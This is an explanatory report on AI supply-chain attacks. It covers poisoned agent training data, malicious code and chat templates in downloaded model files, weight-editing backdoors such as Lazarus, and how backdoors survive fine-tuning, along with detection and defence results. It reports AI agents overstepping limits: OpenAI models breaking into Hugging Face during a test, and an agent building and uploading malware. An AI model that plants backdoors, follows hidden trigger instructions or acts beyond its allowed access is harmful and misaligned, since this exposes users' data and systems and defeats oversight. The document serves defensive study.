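Boisvert and colleagues studied an attacker who wants an agent to send private information to an outside server whenever a trigger appears. The attacker can supply poisoned recordings for the training dataset, plant a backdoor in the base model, or tamper with the environment in which the teacher works. In the last case, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output. The teacher follows them while being recorded, and the recording becomes a training example, so the attacker poisons the dataset without directly modifying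 it.

The researchers tried all three on τ-Bench, a simulated customer-service job, and on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of websites.

| Point of entry | Benchmark | Poison | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | τ-Bench | 100 examples (2.5%) | 97.1% |
| Dataset | WebArena | 454 examples (1%) | 99.1% |
| Teacher's environment | τ-Bench | 200 examples (5%) | 100% |
| Teacher's environment | WebArena | 1,242 examples (2.3%) | 91.7% |
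| Base model | τ-Bench | 50% of the data used to plant the backdoor | Above 90% after clean fine-tuning |
| Base model | WebArena | 25% of the data used to plant the backdoor | 100% after clean fine-tuning |

On τ-Bench, the attack never succeeded with 40 poisoned examples, succeeded 1% of the time with 80, and almost always succeeded with 100. On WebArena, it began to work at about 225 examples. Larger models were no safer. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the attack's success rate was 47% for a model with 3 billion parameters and above 99% for those with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The poisoned agents did their ordinary tasks about as well as cleanly trained ones, so a buyer who measured only performance would not have noticed the attack.

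The trigger in the attack on the teacher's environment was the same hidden instruction that had fooled the teacher. Models already obeyed it 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena before the poisoned training, and almost every time afterward. The attack also removes one advantage of synthetic data, because a teacher that browses the live web is again reading pages written by strangers. NNetNav uses other models to check the quality of its recordings, but these checks did not filter out the poisoned ones.

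The defences did poorly, with a few exceptions. The first three rows of the table cover defences that screen the training data. *Watch the Weights* looks for unusual activity inside a fine-tuned model, and the GPT-5 models judged an agent's actions as it worked. Each cell gives the share of malicious items caught, then the share of clean items wrongly flagged (the false-positive rate).

| Defence | WebArena | τ-Bench |
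|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard, poisoned dataset | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, poisoned dataset | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% |
| AprielGuard, poisoned environment | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| *Watch the Weights*, backdoored base model | 100% / 100% | 100% / 97% |
| GPT-5 nano as judge | 89.1% / 0% | 87.5% / 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini as judge | 100% / 0% | 0% / 89.2% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 29.1% / 0% | 23.1% / 34.3% |

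Two other screening models, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard, caught about 1% or less. GPT-5 mini was perfect on one benchmark but useless on the other, probably because sending data to a server is normal in some jobs and suspicious in others. AprielGuard's 69.3% detection rate would still leave about 380 poisoned examples in the WebArena dataset. Boisvert and colleagues consider that more than enough for an attack, but their figures are less clear, because 380 falls between the 225 examples that barely worked and the 454 that nearly always did.

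All the training was supervised fine-tuning on recordings. Many developers follow this with reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for completing tasks. The researchers expect the backdoor to remain after reinforcement learning because the poisoned agent completes its tasks, but they did not test this.

### What to ask a supplier

A buyer can't establish that synthetic data is safe by reading it, so they need to know which model wrote it, including the exact version, who had fine-tuned it and what instructions it was following. The instructions matter because a few short sentences were enough to give the teachers in the number experiments their preferences. For recordings of agents, the buyer should also ask which websites and tools the teacher used and who controlled them. The same questions apply to supposedly human-written data if contractors may have used a model to write it.

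It also helps to ask how much data the supplier discarded. In the experiment with the file-deleting teacher, the filter rejected between 155 and 336 of 400 recordings, but at most three from the control teachers. The high rejection rate would have been an obvious warning to the supplier, but a buyer who received only the remaining recordings would not have seen it.

If a supplier does not know its teacher model's history or refuses to disclose it, the buyer can ask for the prompts and have a different model of its choice answer them. At the prices assumed earlier, this costs $50 for 10,000 answers, although recordings of agents would cost more. Replacing the teacher helps only if the buyer has better reason to trust the new one.

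A more direct check may eventually be possible. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovered a teacher's hidden instruction from the data it had written, even when students did not pick up the trait. Because the method searches for an instruction, it may not work on a teacher whose trait came from fine-tuning.

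## Malicious code in downloaded model files

A pre-trained model comes as a package of files, some of which can do harm even if nothing is wrong with the weights. The package usually includes settings, a tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and a chat template, a small program that turns each conversation into the text the model reads. Some packages also include Python programs that the model needs to run. An attacker can tamper with these files without poisoning a dataset or training anything.

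Many publishers now store weights in safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and a description of how they are arranged. It prevents only some of these attacks.

| Part of the package | What an attacker can do with it | Does safetensors prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights saved with Python's pickle | Run a program when the user opens the file | Yes |
| Extra Python files | Run a program once the user permits it | No |
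| Chat template | Add hidden instructions to the user's prompts | No |
| Unused space after the weights | Store malware for something else to extract | Yes |

### Programs that run when a model loads

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the data, and these can run any program on the computer that opens the file. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for neural networks, saved weights this way for years. From version 2.6, its default settings block such code, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Organisations that use an older version or have turned the protection off are still exposed. Safetensors, an alternative format for saving weights, doesn't store executable code.

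A model package can contain safe weights and an unsafe Python program. Developers of new model designs often supply their own code because the standard software doesn't support the design yet. The user allows this code to run by turning on the `trust_remote_code` setting, and it can then start before the weights have loaded. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* that nearly half of the top 60 text-generation models on Hugging Face need such code. A firm that banned custom code would therefore have to give up many of the most popular models. Li, Zhou and colleagues also cite a count of more than 45,000 repositories with automatically executed code on five platforms, and none of the platforms isolates that code from the rest of the user's system.

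Attackers began to exploit this setting on a large scale in September 2026. The security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories, uploaded from seven accounts, that posed as small test versions of the Qwen2 model. The most popular one contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner, and it had 28,412 downloads by late October, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. Pluto Security warns that the number of downloads is not the number of infections. It estimates that the attacker's main wallet received only about $5,000, so most downloads probably led to little or no mining. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the server, which could be worth far more than the mining.

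Running the code on a computer with no internet connection doesn't fully solve the problem. Li and colleagues wrote malicious code that looks like part of an ordinary model definition. While a firm fine-tunes the model, the code searches the private training data for passwords and access keys, then trains the model to repeat them in reply to particular questions. Once the firm puts the model online, the attacker asks those questions to get the secrets. In the main experiments, which used a model of 3 billion weights and secrets the researchers had planted, the attack succeeded more than 98% of the time.

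### A template that rewrites the prompt

A chat model receives each conversation as one long text. The chat template assembles this text each time the model replies, marking which parts came from the user and which from the model's operator. An attacker can create a backdoor without changing the model's weights by adding a few lines to the template. When the user's message contains a trigger, these lines insert an instruction, hidden from the user, that seems to come from the operator. Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as it would from a clean template, so an accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

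Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested poisoned chat templates on 18 open-weight models from seven families. One template instructed the models to give wrong but plausible answers to factual questions when a trigger was present, which lowered average accuracy from 90% to 15%. One model answered that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest. The trigger and the poisoned template each had little effect alone. A second template made the models include a web address chosen by the attacker, with an average success rate of 90% when the address was visible and 81% when it was hidden in the answer's formatting. In repeat tests on three of the models, results differed little across four common programs for running them.

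Agents can do more damage because they act on the hidden instruction. In all four trials in a mock online shop, a shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the attacker's server and then completed the purchase as normal. A coding agent added a malicious script to the website it was building in all five of its trials. These were small demonstrations, but in larger tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, attacks also succeeded 61% and 69% of the time against two of the three models. The rate for the third, Qwen3-8B, was only 19%, mostly because its reasoning stayed on the user's task or ran out of space before it acted.

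Existing defences against agent hijacking did little because they scan for malicious instructions in the emails, web pages and tool descriptions that an agent reads. One defence cut the attack success rate on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but left the agent unable to complete any ordinary tasks. Models that follow instructions more faithfully tended to be more vulnerable, so switching to a more capable model may not help. Two of the researchers work for Pillar Security, which had publicised hidden instructions in templates in 2025.

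### Five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories

By November 2026 attackers were targeting real users with poisoned templates. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan by the security project Malspark of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models from two actors, downloaded 2,428 times in total. "Victims" in the title is too strong, because Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and a download does not show that anyone ran the malware.

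All five were in GGUF, a format that packs the weights, settings and chat template into a single file and is popular for running models locally. The beginning of a GGUF file specifies where the weights end, and the programs that load it ignore anything after that point. One actor, known as Mir2k, used this space in two models to hide a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The program does nothing until something extracts it. On the day of the scan, Mir2k changed both chat templates so that the models would output a request for users to run a line of code that extracts and starts the program.

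Inspecting the templates a day earlier would not have revealed the attack. Users can avoid later changes by downloading a fixed version of a repository, but the file would still contain the hidden program. The Safetensors format prevents a program from being hidden this way because its loader rejects files with leftover data. However, models in that format come with the same kind of template in a separate file, so they are still vulnerable to the method used by the second actor, timdedid. When triggered, timdedid's template gave any agent with command-line access instructions to download and run a script.

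Five models in 3.27 million repositories is about one in 655,000, but the count covers only GGUF files with a malicious template or hidden data that were still online on 26 November. It excludes malicious pickle files and Python programs, anything Hugging Face had already removed, and Spaces, the small web applications that users host on the hub. Attackers used 3,501 Spaces to advertise fake cheats for computer games, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026). Such a scan would also not detect backdoors in the weights.

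The ratio is also a poor measure of the risk to a typical user, who doesn't pick repositories at random. Attackers choose names that people are looking for, and the most popular fake Qwen2 model had almost 12 times as many downloads as all five of Malspark's models combined.

### Malware published by an AI agent

Two days before the Malspark scan, a new Hugging Face account published what looked like a fine-tuned Llama model. The security company JFrog found that it was a program for stealing passwords and keys, and concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it. According to ThreatRoundup's account of JFrog's findings, the agent was ARTEX, a hacking tool running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog has not identified the person directing it.

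The agent tried three attacks at once, using a custom Python program, two pickle files and a chat template meant to break out of the software that runs it. Current default settings in PyTorch and Hugging Face's transformers library block the pickle files and the template, but some servers run templates without that protection. The Python program runs on the computer of anyone who has allowed custom code.

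Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent ran the malware on its own machine. The malware sent the data it stole to a Hugging Face repository, so the agent published its own OpenAI key and database password. Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, uploaded a second model that contained malicious code but no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

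The malware sent stolen data to Hugging Face, where its victims download models, so a company that watches for connections to unfamiliar servers might not have noticed. ThreatRoundup recommends letting the machines that load models download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. Few organisations need those machines to publish anything, so this restriction should cause little disruption.

### Imitating a well-known publisher

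In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. Within weeks, a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter had copied the model's description almost word for word. The repository included a loading program that installed information-stealing malware on Windows computers. It reached Hugging Face's list of trending models and had more than 200,000 downloads before the company removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

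Fogel and colleagues point out that users treat a high download count as an informal sign of safety. The fake filter had a high count, a prominent position and a professional description, and the clearest sign of fraud on its page was the account name. A careful user would reach the model through a link on OpenAI's website. This is harder for GGUF files, because the original developer often publishes only the full-size weights, and volunteers make the smaller versions that most people run. The user then has to trust a volunteer whose name they may not recognize.

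### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Even a model from the right account can be unsafe if the hub that stores it is compromised. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI (2026) later confirmed that its models were responsible. During an internal test of their hacking ability, the models had searched for the answers. They got in through a malicious dataset, which ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers when the hub automatically processed it.

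The intruder reached some internal datasets and several of the hub's credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and the company verified that its published software was clean. The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), adds that the intruder accessed no customer content except five datasets that seem to be connected with the test.

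*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the absence of unauthorised software releases does not show that the intruder lacked the access to change software. The finding that public models were untouched is still credible, partly because altering them would not have helped the agent with its test. A saboteur who got as far would have had a reason to alter them, and could have reached even users who had carefully checked the publisher's name.

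Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the exposed credentials. It also tightened access to its clusters and changed its alert system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day. As a precaution, it advised users to replace their access tokens, the keys that let a program act on a user's behalf. Someone with a publisher's token could upload an altered model under the publisher's name.

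### What the hub's scanners miss

Hugging Face checks uploaded models for known malware and dangerous pickle instructions, and also scans them with tools from Protect AI and JFrog. These checks help against the attacks they were designed to detect, but attackers have hidden pickle code from one scanner by compressing the file in an unexpected format.

The scanners do much worse with custom code and templates. Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners missed the fake Qwen2 models because they looked for known malware and risky file types, and did not detect what the Python code would do. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several models with poisoned templates, and none of the hub's scans flagged them. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, but neither committed to fixing it. Düzgün says that antivirus programs do not recognise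 the compressed malware in one of Mir2k's files.

False alarms are also a problem. Adding JFrog's scanner reportedly eliminated 96% of the false alarms about malicious models on Hugging Face. This figure does not give the false-positive rate, which also depends on how many clean models the hub scanned.

The simplest way to check a downloaded template is to compare it with the one in the original developer's repository. Fogel and colleagues have published a tool for this, but they consider the method impractical on a large scale because many publishers change templates for good reasons, such as adding safety instructions, and the comparison would flag every change. They also suggest scanning for the typical structure of a backdoor, which would have caught two of their poisoned files, but an attacker can disguise that structure. *BadTemplate* (2026), another paper on the same attack, proposes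 having a language model judge each template.

Checking templates by hand may be more practical than Fogel and colleagues suggest. By their count, the roughly 180,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct templates in April 2026. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 520 hours, or three months of full-time work, and then read only new ones. A firm that uses three downloaded models has three templates to compare.

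## Backdoors in the weights of pre-trained models

A downloaded model can come from the right publisher, with harmless files and an untouched chat template, and still have a backdoor in its weights. An attacker can put it there by training the model further on poisoned examples, which changes many weights a little. The attacker can also calculate new values for a few weights and write them into the file. The safetensors format doesn't protect against either method, because the altered file still contains only numbers.

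Fine-tuning the model on clean data sometimes removes the backdoor, but an attacker can make it much harder to remove if they expect the fine-tuning.

### From American to Swedish road signs

The first widely known demonstration was *BadNets* (2017) by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. They planted a backdoor in a model for recognizing US traffic signs, so that a small sticker on a stop sign made the model classify it as a speed-limit sign.

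They then adapted the model for Sweden, as a buyer might, by keeping its early layers and retraining the last ones on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The Swedish model worked normally on signs without the trigger, but the trigger cut its accuracy by 25% on average. The early layers still responded strongly to the trigger, and the new last layers had not been trained to ignore that response. Retraining had replaced the layers that turned a sticker into "speed limit", so the attacker could still cause mistakes but could no longer reliably control which wrong answer the model gave.

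### Editing seven neurons

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers published *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a way to plant a backdoor in a language model with hardly any training. They call the method Lazarus because it revives neurons (the processing units in a network's layers) that the model barely uses.

A language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Each neuron in the last layer calculates one number from this list, its activation *a*, and multiplies it by its output weights *d*. The model adds the result, *a* × *d*, to the list and uses the total to choose the next token. Some neurons contribute almost nothing on ordinary text. In two models, switching off 128 of them changed the predictions very little on average.

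An attacker can therefore take over a few of these neurons without damaging the model's normal abilities. Lazarus changes the weights that control when each neuron becomes active, so that it responds only to the trigger and only at one point in the attacker's command. It also changes the output weights so that the neuron makes one particular token the most likely. Each neuron produces one token of the command, in order, so the attacker needs as many neurons as the command has tokens.

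The researchers edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model that operates a computer through typed commands. They used 23 example sessions, only seven of which contained the trigger. The edited model predicted the whole command in at least 98.8% of new sessions with the trigger, whether the trigger was in the user's request or in text the agent encountered later. It never did so in the more than 2,100 sessions without the trigger in each test, so the true false-activation rate is probably below 0.15%.

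The attack was less reliable in Qwen3.6-27B. Editing six neurons gave a success rate of 51.0% with 23 example sessions and 83.7% with 2,393. Agents require commands in different formats. When the researchers tried to cover several formats with one edit, the Qwen model got the complete command right in 26% of cases for one format it had been fitted to, 75% for another, and 40% for a new one.

All these rates come from recorded sessions. The researchers checked whether the model predicted each token of the command, given the correct tokens before it. An agent working freely has to produce the earlier tokens itself, so its success rate could be lower.

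The edited Qwen model's benchmark scores stayed close to the original's. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the original solved 41 of 88 and two edited versions solved 37 each. Each model had one attempt per task, so the difference could be chance. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the average score fell from 61.7% to 57.5% in one version and to 60.4% in the other. A buyer who saw only the edited model's scores would have no reason to suspect that it had been edited.

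Attackers may not need much expertise either. An AI agent, Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, came up with the central idea by itself in February 2026. Microsoft's researchers shared it with outside security teams and spent months testing it and developing defences before publishing.

Lazarus is one of several editing methods. Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, edited chat models so that a trigger switches off their refusals. Suppose one part of a layer multiplies its input *k* by a table of weights *W*. The researchers add a change Δ to the table, chosen so that

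Δ*k* = 0

for the inputs that this part receives from clean text. The layer's output, (*W* + Δ)*k*, is then the same as before. The trigger produces a different *k*, and for that one Δ pushes the model towards complying.

On one set of harmful requests, the edit raised the success rate for Llama-2-7b-chat from 0% to 60.0% with the trigger, but only to 1.0% without it. On another set, the rate rose from 5.7% to 80.4% with the trigger and to 9.7% without it. In practice, Δ*k* is only approximately zero, and it can be larger for clean text that differs from the attacker's sample.

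### Looking for the edited neurons

The edits that make Lazarus work also leave traces in the weights. For example, an edited neuron may have unusually large output weights, or output weights that point strongly towards a single token. Zeng and colleagues combined five measurements of such traces into a detector that does not need a copy of the original model. They also gave each checkpoint to two AI agents, which had two hours to inspect it and no hint of where to look.

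| Check | Edited checkpoints caught | Clean checkpoints wrongly flagged | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with five measurements | 91.4% | 9.7% | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% | 27% of edited, 99% of clean |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% | 3% of edited, 5% of clean |

The detector's percentages come from a small test, in which it caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. With so few clean checkpoints, the true false-positive rate could be from about 2% to 26%. The edited checkpoints were variants of the same three base models that the researchers used to build the detector. The detector might miss other kinds of edits.

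Even a 9.7% false-alarm rate would overwhelm a model hub. If 10 of 10,000 checkpoints had such a backdoor, the detector would catch about nine of them and also flag about 970 clean ones. The rate is more manageable for a firm that is considering three models and can choose another when the detector flags one.

GPT-6 Astra almost never flagged a clean checkpoint as edited, but it almost never declared one clean either. Opus 5.5 did give answers, but it wrongly declared 47 of the 114 edited checkpoints clean. For both agents, a finding that a checkpoint was edited is therefore more reliable than a finding that it is clean.

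According to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026), comparing a checkpoint with the model it came from is more reliable. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas Lazarus makes large changes to a few. The comparison only works if the buyer can get the original weights and trusts them. If an employee edits a model before its first release, the public has no clean copy to compare it with.

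### Why fine-tuning can leave a backdoor alone

During fine-tuning, the training program calculates a gradient for every weight, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the error. In the simplest kind of training, each weight then moves in proportion to its gradient. A neuron adds *a* × *d* to the model's list of numbers. If *s* is the gradient of the error with respect to that list, then the gradient for the output weights is

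*a* × *s*.

The gradient for a neuron's output weights is proportional to the neuron's activation, *a*. When *a* is zero, the weights don't change, however wrong the model's answer is. When *a* is 0.001, they change a thousandth as much as they would if *a* were 1. A neuron that responds only to the trigger is inactive throughout a clean dataset, so fine-tuning on that dataset barely changes its output weights.

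The weights that control when the neuron becomes active can be protected in the same way. In the models that Zeng and colleagues edited, these weights produce a score, and a smooth function turns strongly negative scores into values close to zero. At a score of −10, the function's output and slope are smaller than 0.001 in magnitude. The gradient for these weights is multiplied by this slope, so training barely changes them either.

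The effect that preserved non-overlapping patterns in Salman and colleagues' simple image model also helps preserve Yin and colleagues' edit. Training changes a layer inside a language model by multiples of the inputs that layer receives. If clean inputs don't overlap with the part of the trigger's input that the edit uses, training on them leaves the layer's response to that part unchanged.

But this reasoning depends on several conditions that real fine-tuning may not meet. The buyer's data may contain the trigger, especially if it is an ordinary phrase or date. The trigger then activates the neuron, the model produces the wrong output and training corrects it. Fine-tuning may also change the earlier layers, so that the neuron receives different inputs and the trigger no longer activates it.

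Many developers train with Adam, which divides each weight's steps by the size of its recent gradients. As a result, a tiny gradient that keeps pointing in the same direction can move a weight about as far as a large one. Another common technique, weight decay, shrinks every weight at each step, whatever its gradient, but usually slowly. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, 10,000 steps shrink a weight by only 1%.

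The argument is also weaker for backdoors that an attacker plants by further training. Such training can spread the backdoor over many weights that the model also uses for ordinary tasks, and training on clean data changes those weights.

### How much clean training removes

Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024) drew wide attention to backdoors in model weights. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and to insert security flaws when it gave a later year. The behaviour survived safety training, including reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that the behaviour became slightly more frequent in one case, though the increase could have been noise or a side effect of better coding.

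Zhan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives a buyer's whole training process. They trained three coding models of different sizes to send a file of passwords to an attacker whenever a certain comment appeared in the code. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 clean records of an agent repairing software, followed by reinforcement learning on similar tasks. They also tested a hardened backdoor, which an attacker had prepared for this kind of training without seeing the buyer's data. The table gives attack success rates, each from 100 cases with the trigger.

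| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Hardened, after fine-tuning | Hardened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, which had worked every time before the buyer's training. Reinforcement learning then changed almost nothing, presumably because a backdoor doesn't reduce the agent's reward if its trigger never appears during training.

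Even a low remaining success rate can be dangerous. In a second test, with the trigger early in the session, the 7-billion-weight model's ordinary backdoor worked in 2% of cases. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an agent that encounters the trigger 50 times has about a 64% chance of sending the passwords at least once.

The researchers explain the difference between the two backdoors with an approximation. Let *B* measure how far the model is from producing the attacker's output when it sees the trigger. One small step of clean training changes *B* as follows:

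*B*(after) ≈ *B*(before) − *η* (*G*<sub>backdoor</sub> · *G*<sub>clean</sub>).

The two *G*s are the gradients for the backdoor and the clean task, and *η* is the step size. If the product in brackets is negative, *B* rises and the backdoor weakens. If it is zero, as it would be if the backdoor and the clean task involved completely separate weights, *B* does not change. If it is positive, the buyer's own training strengthens the backdoor. At all three sizes, the product was negative for the ordinary backdoor and slightly positive for the hardened one.

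The approximation covers a single step, but the directions change during training, which may be why the hardened backdoors still lost some of their effect. The backdoor's strength before fine-tuning also mattered. In models with a similar product, the weakest backdoors fell to 23% and the strongest kept up to 95%.

This attack reduced the number of software problems the largest model solved from 101 of 300 to 20. A buyer who compared the lower score with the original developer's published score would have noticed the drop. But the backdoors in Boisvert and colleagues' base models did little harm to ordinary work and survived clean fine-tuning, so a backdoor's effects vary a great deal with the attack and the training.

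The trigger can also be something that fine-tuning data is likely to contain. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input. Language models encode each token's position in a text, so a model can learn to behave differently once the text is long enough. In a classification task, the attack had an average success rate of 91% with 90 poisoned examples. A filter that removes odd-looking words did little to stop it because the trigger didn't depend on any particular word.

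In one version, a long enough question made the model reveal its operator's confidential instructions, including instructions it had never seen in training. Fine-tuning this model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, reduced the attack success rate from nearly 100% to about 40%. Accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had the backdoor, so the buyer's tests would have shown nothing unusual. Some of the articles were probably long enough to count as triggers. If so, training on clean examples that contained the trigger weakened the backdoor without eliminating it.

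An attacker also doesn't have to supply a trigger based on length, because an ordinary user could set it off by talking for long enough. In another experiment, the backdoor made a model try to email the conversation to an outside address. It did so correctly in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens and 75% of those with at least 700, though only 32 conversations were that long.

### Backdoors that wake up after fine-tuning

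Cleaning has completely removed some older backdoors. One backdoor for image models relied on the buyer leaving the early layers unchanged. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) report in *Poison-then-Hide* that the backdoor's success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the buyer retrained every layer. They found that the success rates of other attacks of this type dropped to between 1% and 3% under realistic conditions.

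Jin and colleagues designed a backdoor that is inactive in the downloaded model and becomes active during fine-tuning. The attacker guesses what task the user will fine-tune the model for, collects similar pictures and simulates the fine-tuning on them. The attacker then trains the model on both the expected task and the backdoor, and finally trains it to suppress the backdoor. The user's fine-tuning on clean pictures undoes this suppression. A test of the downloaded model would reveal little even if it included the trigger, so the user would have to test again after fine-tuning.

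The researchers tried this on microscope images of tissue, some of which contained tumours. The buyer fine-tuned the model on clean images from three hospitals and used it on images from a fourth. Adding the trigger, a faint pattern spread over the image, changed the model's output from a correct "tumour" to "no tumour" in 72% of the images with tumours. In a test with aerial photographs, the trigger made the model classify 87% of the images without a parking lot as "parking lot".

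An attacker has to roughly guess the buyer's task, and the researchers do not claim that the backdoor works for unrelated tasks. The attacker also needs a way to add the pattern to the pictures the buyer's model receives, which would be difficult inside a hospital. Six of the seven defences the researchers tried failed to remove the backdoor reliably, either because the defence made the model much less accurate or because the backdoor returned after fine-tuning on clean data. The seventh, CLIP-Inspector, repaired models, but it works only on CLIP, a family of image models.

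Compression can also damage faint patterns. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, point out that people usually store pictures as JPEGs or in similar formats, which save space by throwing away fine detail. Many invisible triggers consist mainly of fine detail, so if somebody compresses a poisoned picture dataset before training, the pattern may be too damaged for the model to learn. The attack success rate falls as compression gets stronger.

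This protection is accidental, and an attacker can get around it. Some formats let whoever compresses a picture choose which areas keep the most detail. The researchers used this option to preserve existing triggers and to create new ones from the compression itself. The files still opened normally in standard software. These results do not show whether compressing a model, in which developers round its weights to save memory, would remove a backdoor, because that is a different operation from compressing pictures.

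### What a coding agent is allowed to do

A backdoor in a chatbot can only produce text, but one in a coding agent can also run commands, because a program called a harness gives the model tools and carries out the commands it writes. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

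In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two Qwen models small enough to run on an ordinary computer. When the trigger appeared in a file or a tool's output, an agent running the model deleted the project, leaked the user's commands or gave the attacker remote access, depending on the version. Planting the backdoor took a single data-centre graphics chip.

The backdoor also took a lot of poisoned data. The researchers added poisoned records to about 2,400 clean records of an agent at work. When the number of poisoned records was at most 10% of the number of clean ones, the backdoor sometimes worked on tasks like those in training but never on unfamiliar software projects. At 50%, it worked on unfamiliar projects in 84% to 95% of cases. Adding that much poisoned data is realistic for an attacker who trains the model and publishes the checkpoint, but much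 less so for one who has to slip examples into somebody else's dataset.

The poisoned training made the models worse at ordinary coding, so the researchers added a short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The smaller model's score on a set of command-line tasks, which had fallen from 31.0% to 24.1%, rose to 35.6%, and its attack success rate rose from 94.8% to 96.2%. A developer looking for a good small model would therefore have a reason to choose the backdoored one. The larger model also kept its backdoor, but its average scores did not return to their original level.

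The backdoor also worked, though less often, in harnesses that the researchers had not used to create it. In the smaller model, its success rate was 97% in Claude Code (the harness used for the poisoned records), 74% in Pi and 37% in Codex CLI.

This attack also depended on remarks that a user could detect. The models wrote out their reasoning before acting, and the poisoned examples taught them to mention the trigger and the hidden command there. Without these remarks, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. A program that reads the reasoning before the harness runs each command might therefore catch the attack. Lazarus forces the tokens of the command directly, so the reasoning might not contain the same warning.

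The harm a triggered backdoor can do depends mostly on the agent's permissions. A command of a few tokens can download and start a much larger program, so a backdoor that uses seven neurons can do as much damage as one that uses a thousand. The program runs with the agent's access, which on a developer's laptop may include passwords, private code and the keys to the company's cloud servers. In an isolated container with a copy of one project and no internet connection, the attack success rate would be the same, but the command could not download anything or send anything out.

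Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need, isolating the code they run, restricting outgoing connections and requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions. These measures do not depend on finding the backdoor, but they offer less protection against models that write insecure code, like the ones in *Sleeper Agents*. An agent needs no special access to write such code, and the harm comes later, when somebody installs it on a system with more access than the agent had.

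### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers created all the backdoors described above. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, according to Pogorelec. None of these studies reports an attacker using a backdoor in a model's weights against real victims.

In 2023 the company Mithril Security publicly demonstrated an attack under nearly real conditions. It edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model, to repeat one chosen falsehood, and uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face. Zeng and colleagues write that the model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. An attacker could have used the same steps.

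The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist. The hub scans do not check for such backdoors, and a backdoor harms no one until someone supplies its trigger, so until then there are no victims to report it. Testers may also find something like a trigger, as they did in DeepSeek-R1, without learning whether anyone planted it.

Another, more reassuring explanation is that criminals who want quick money have little reason to put backdoors in weights while a faster method still works. A malicious program in a model package can steal passwords as soon as someone loads the model, whereas a backdoor in the weights does nothing until it is triggered and may not survive the buyer's training. A backdoor would suit an attacker who wants long-term access to a particular organisation, but that kind of attack is also the least likely to become public.

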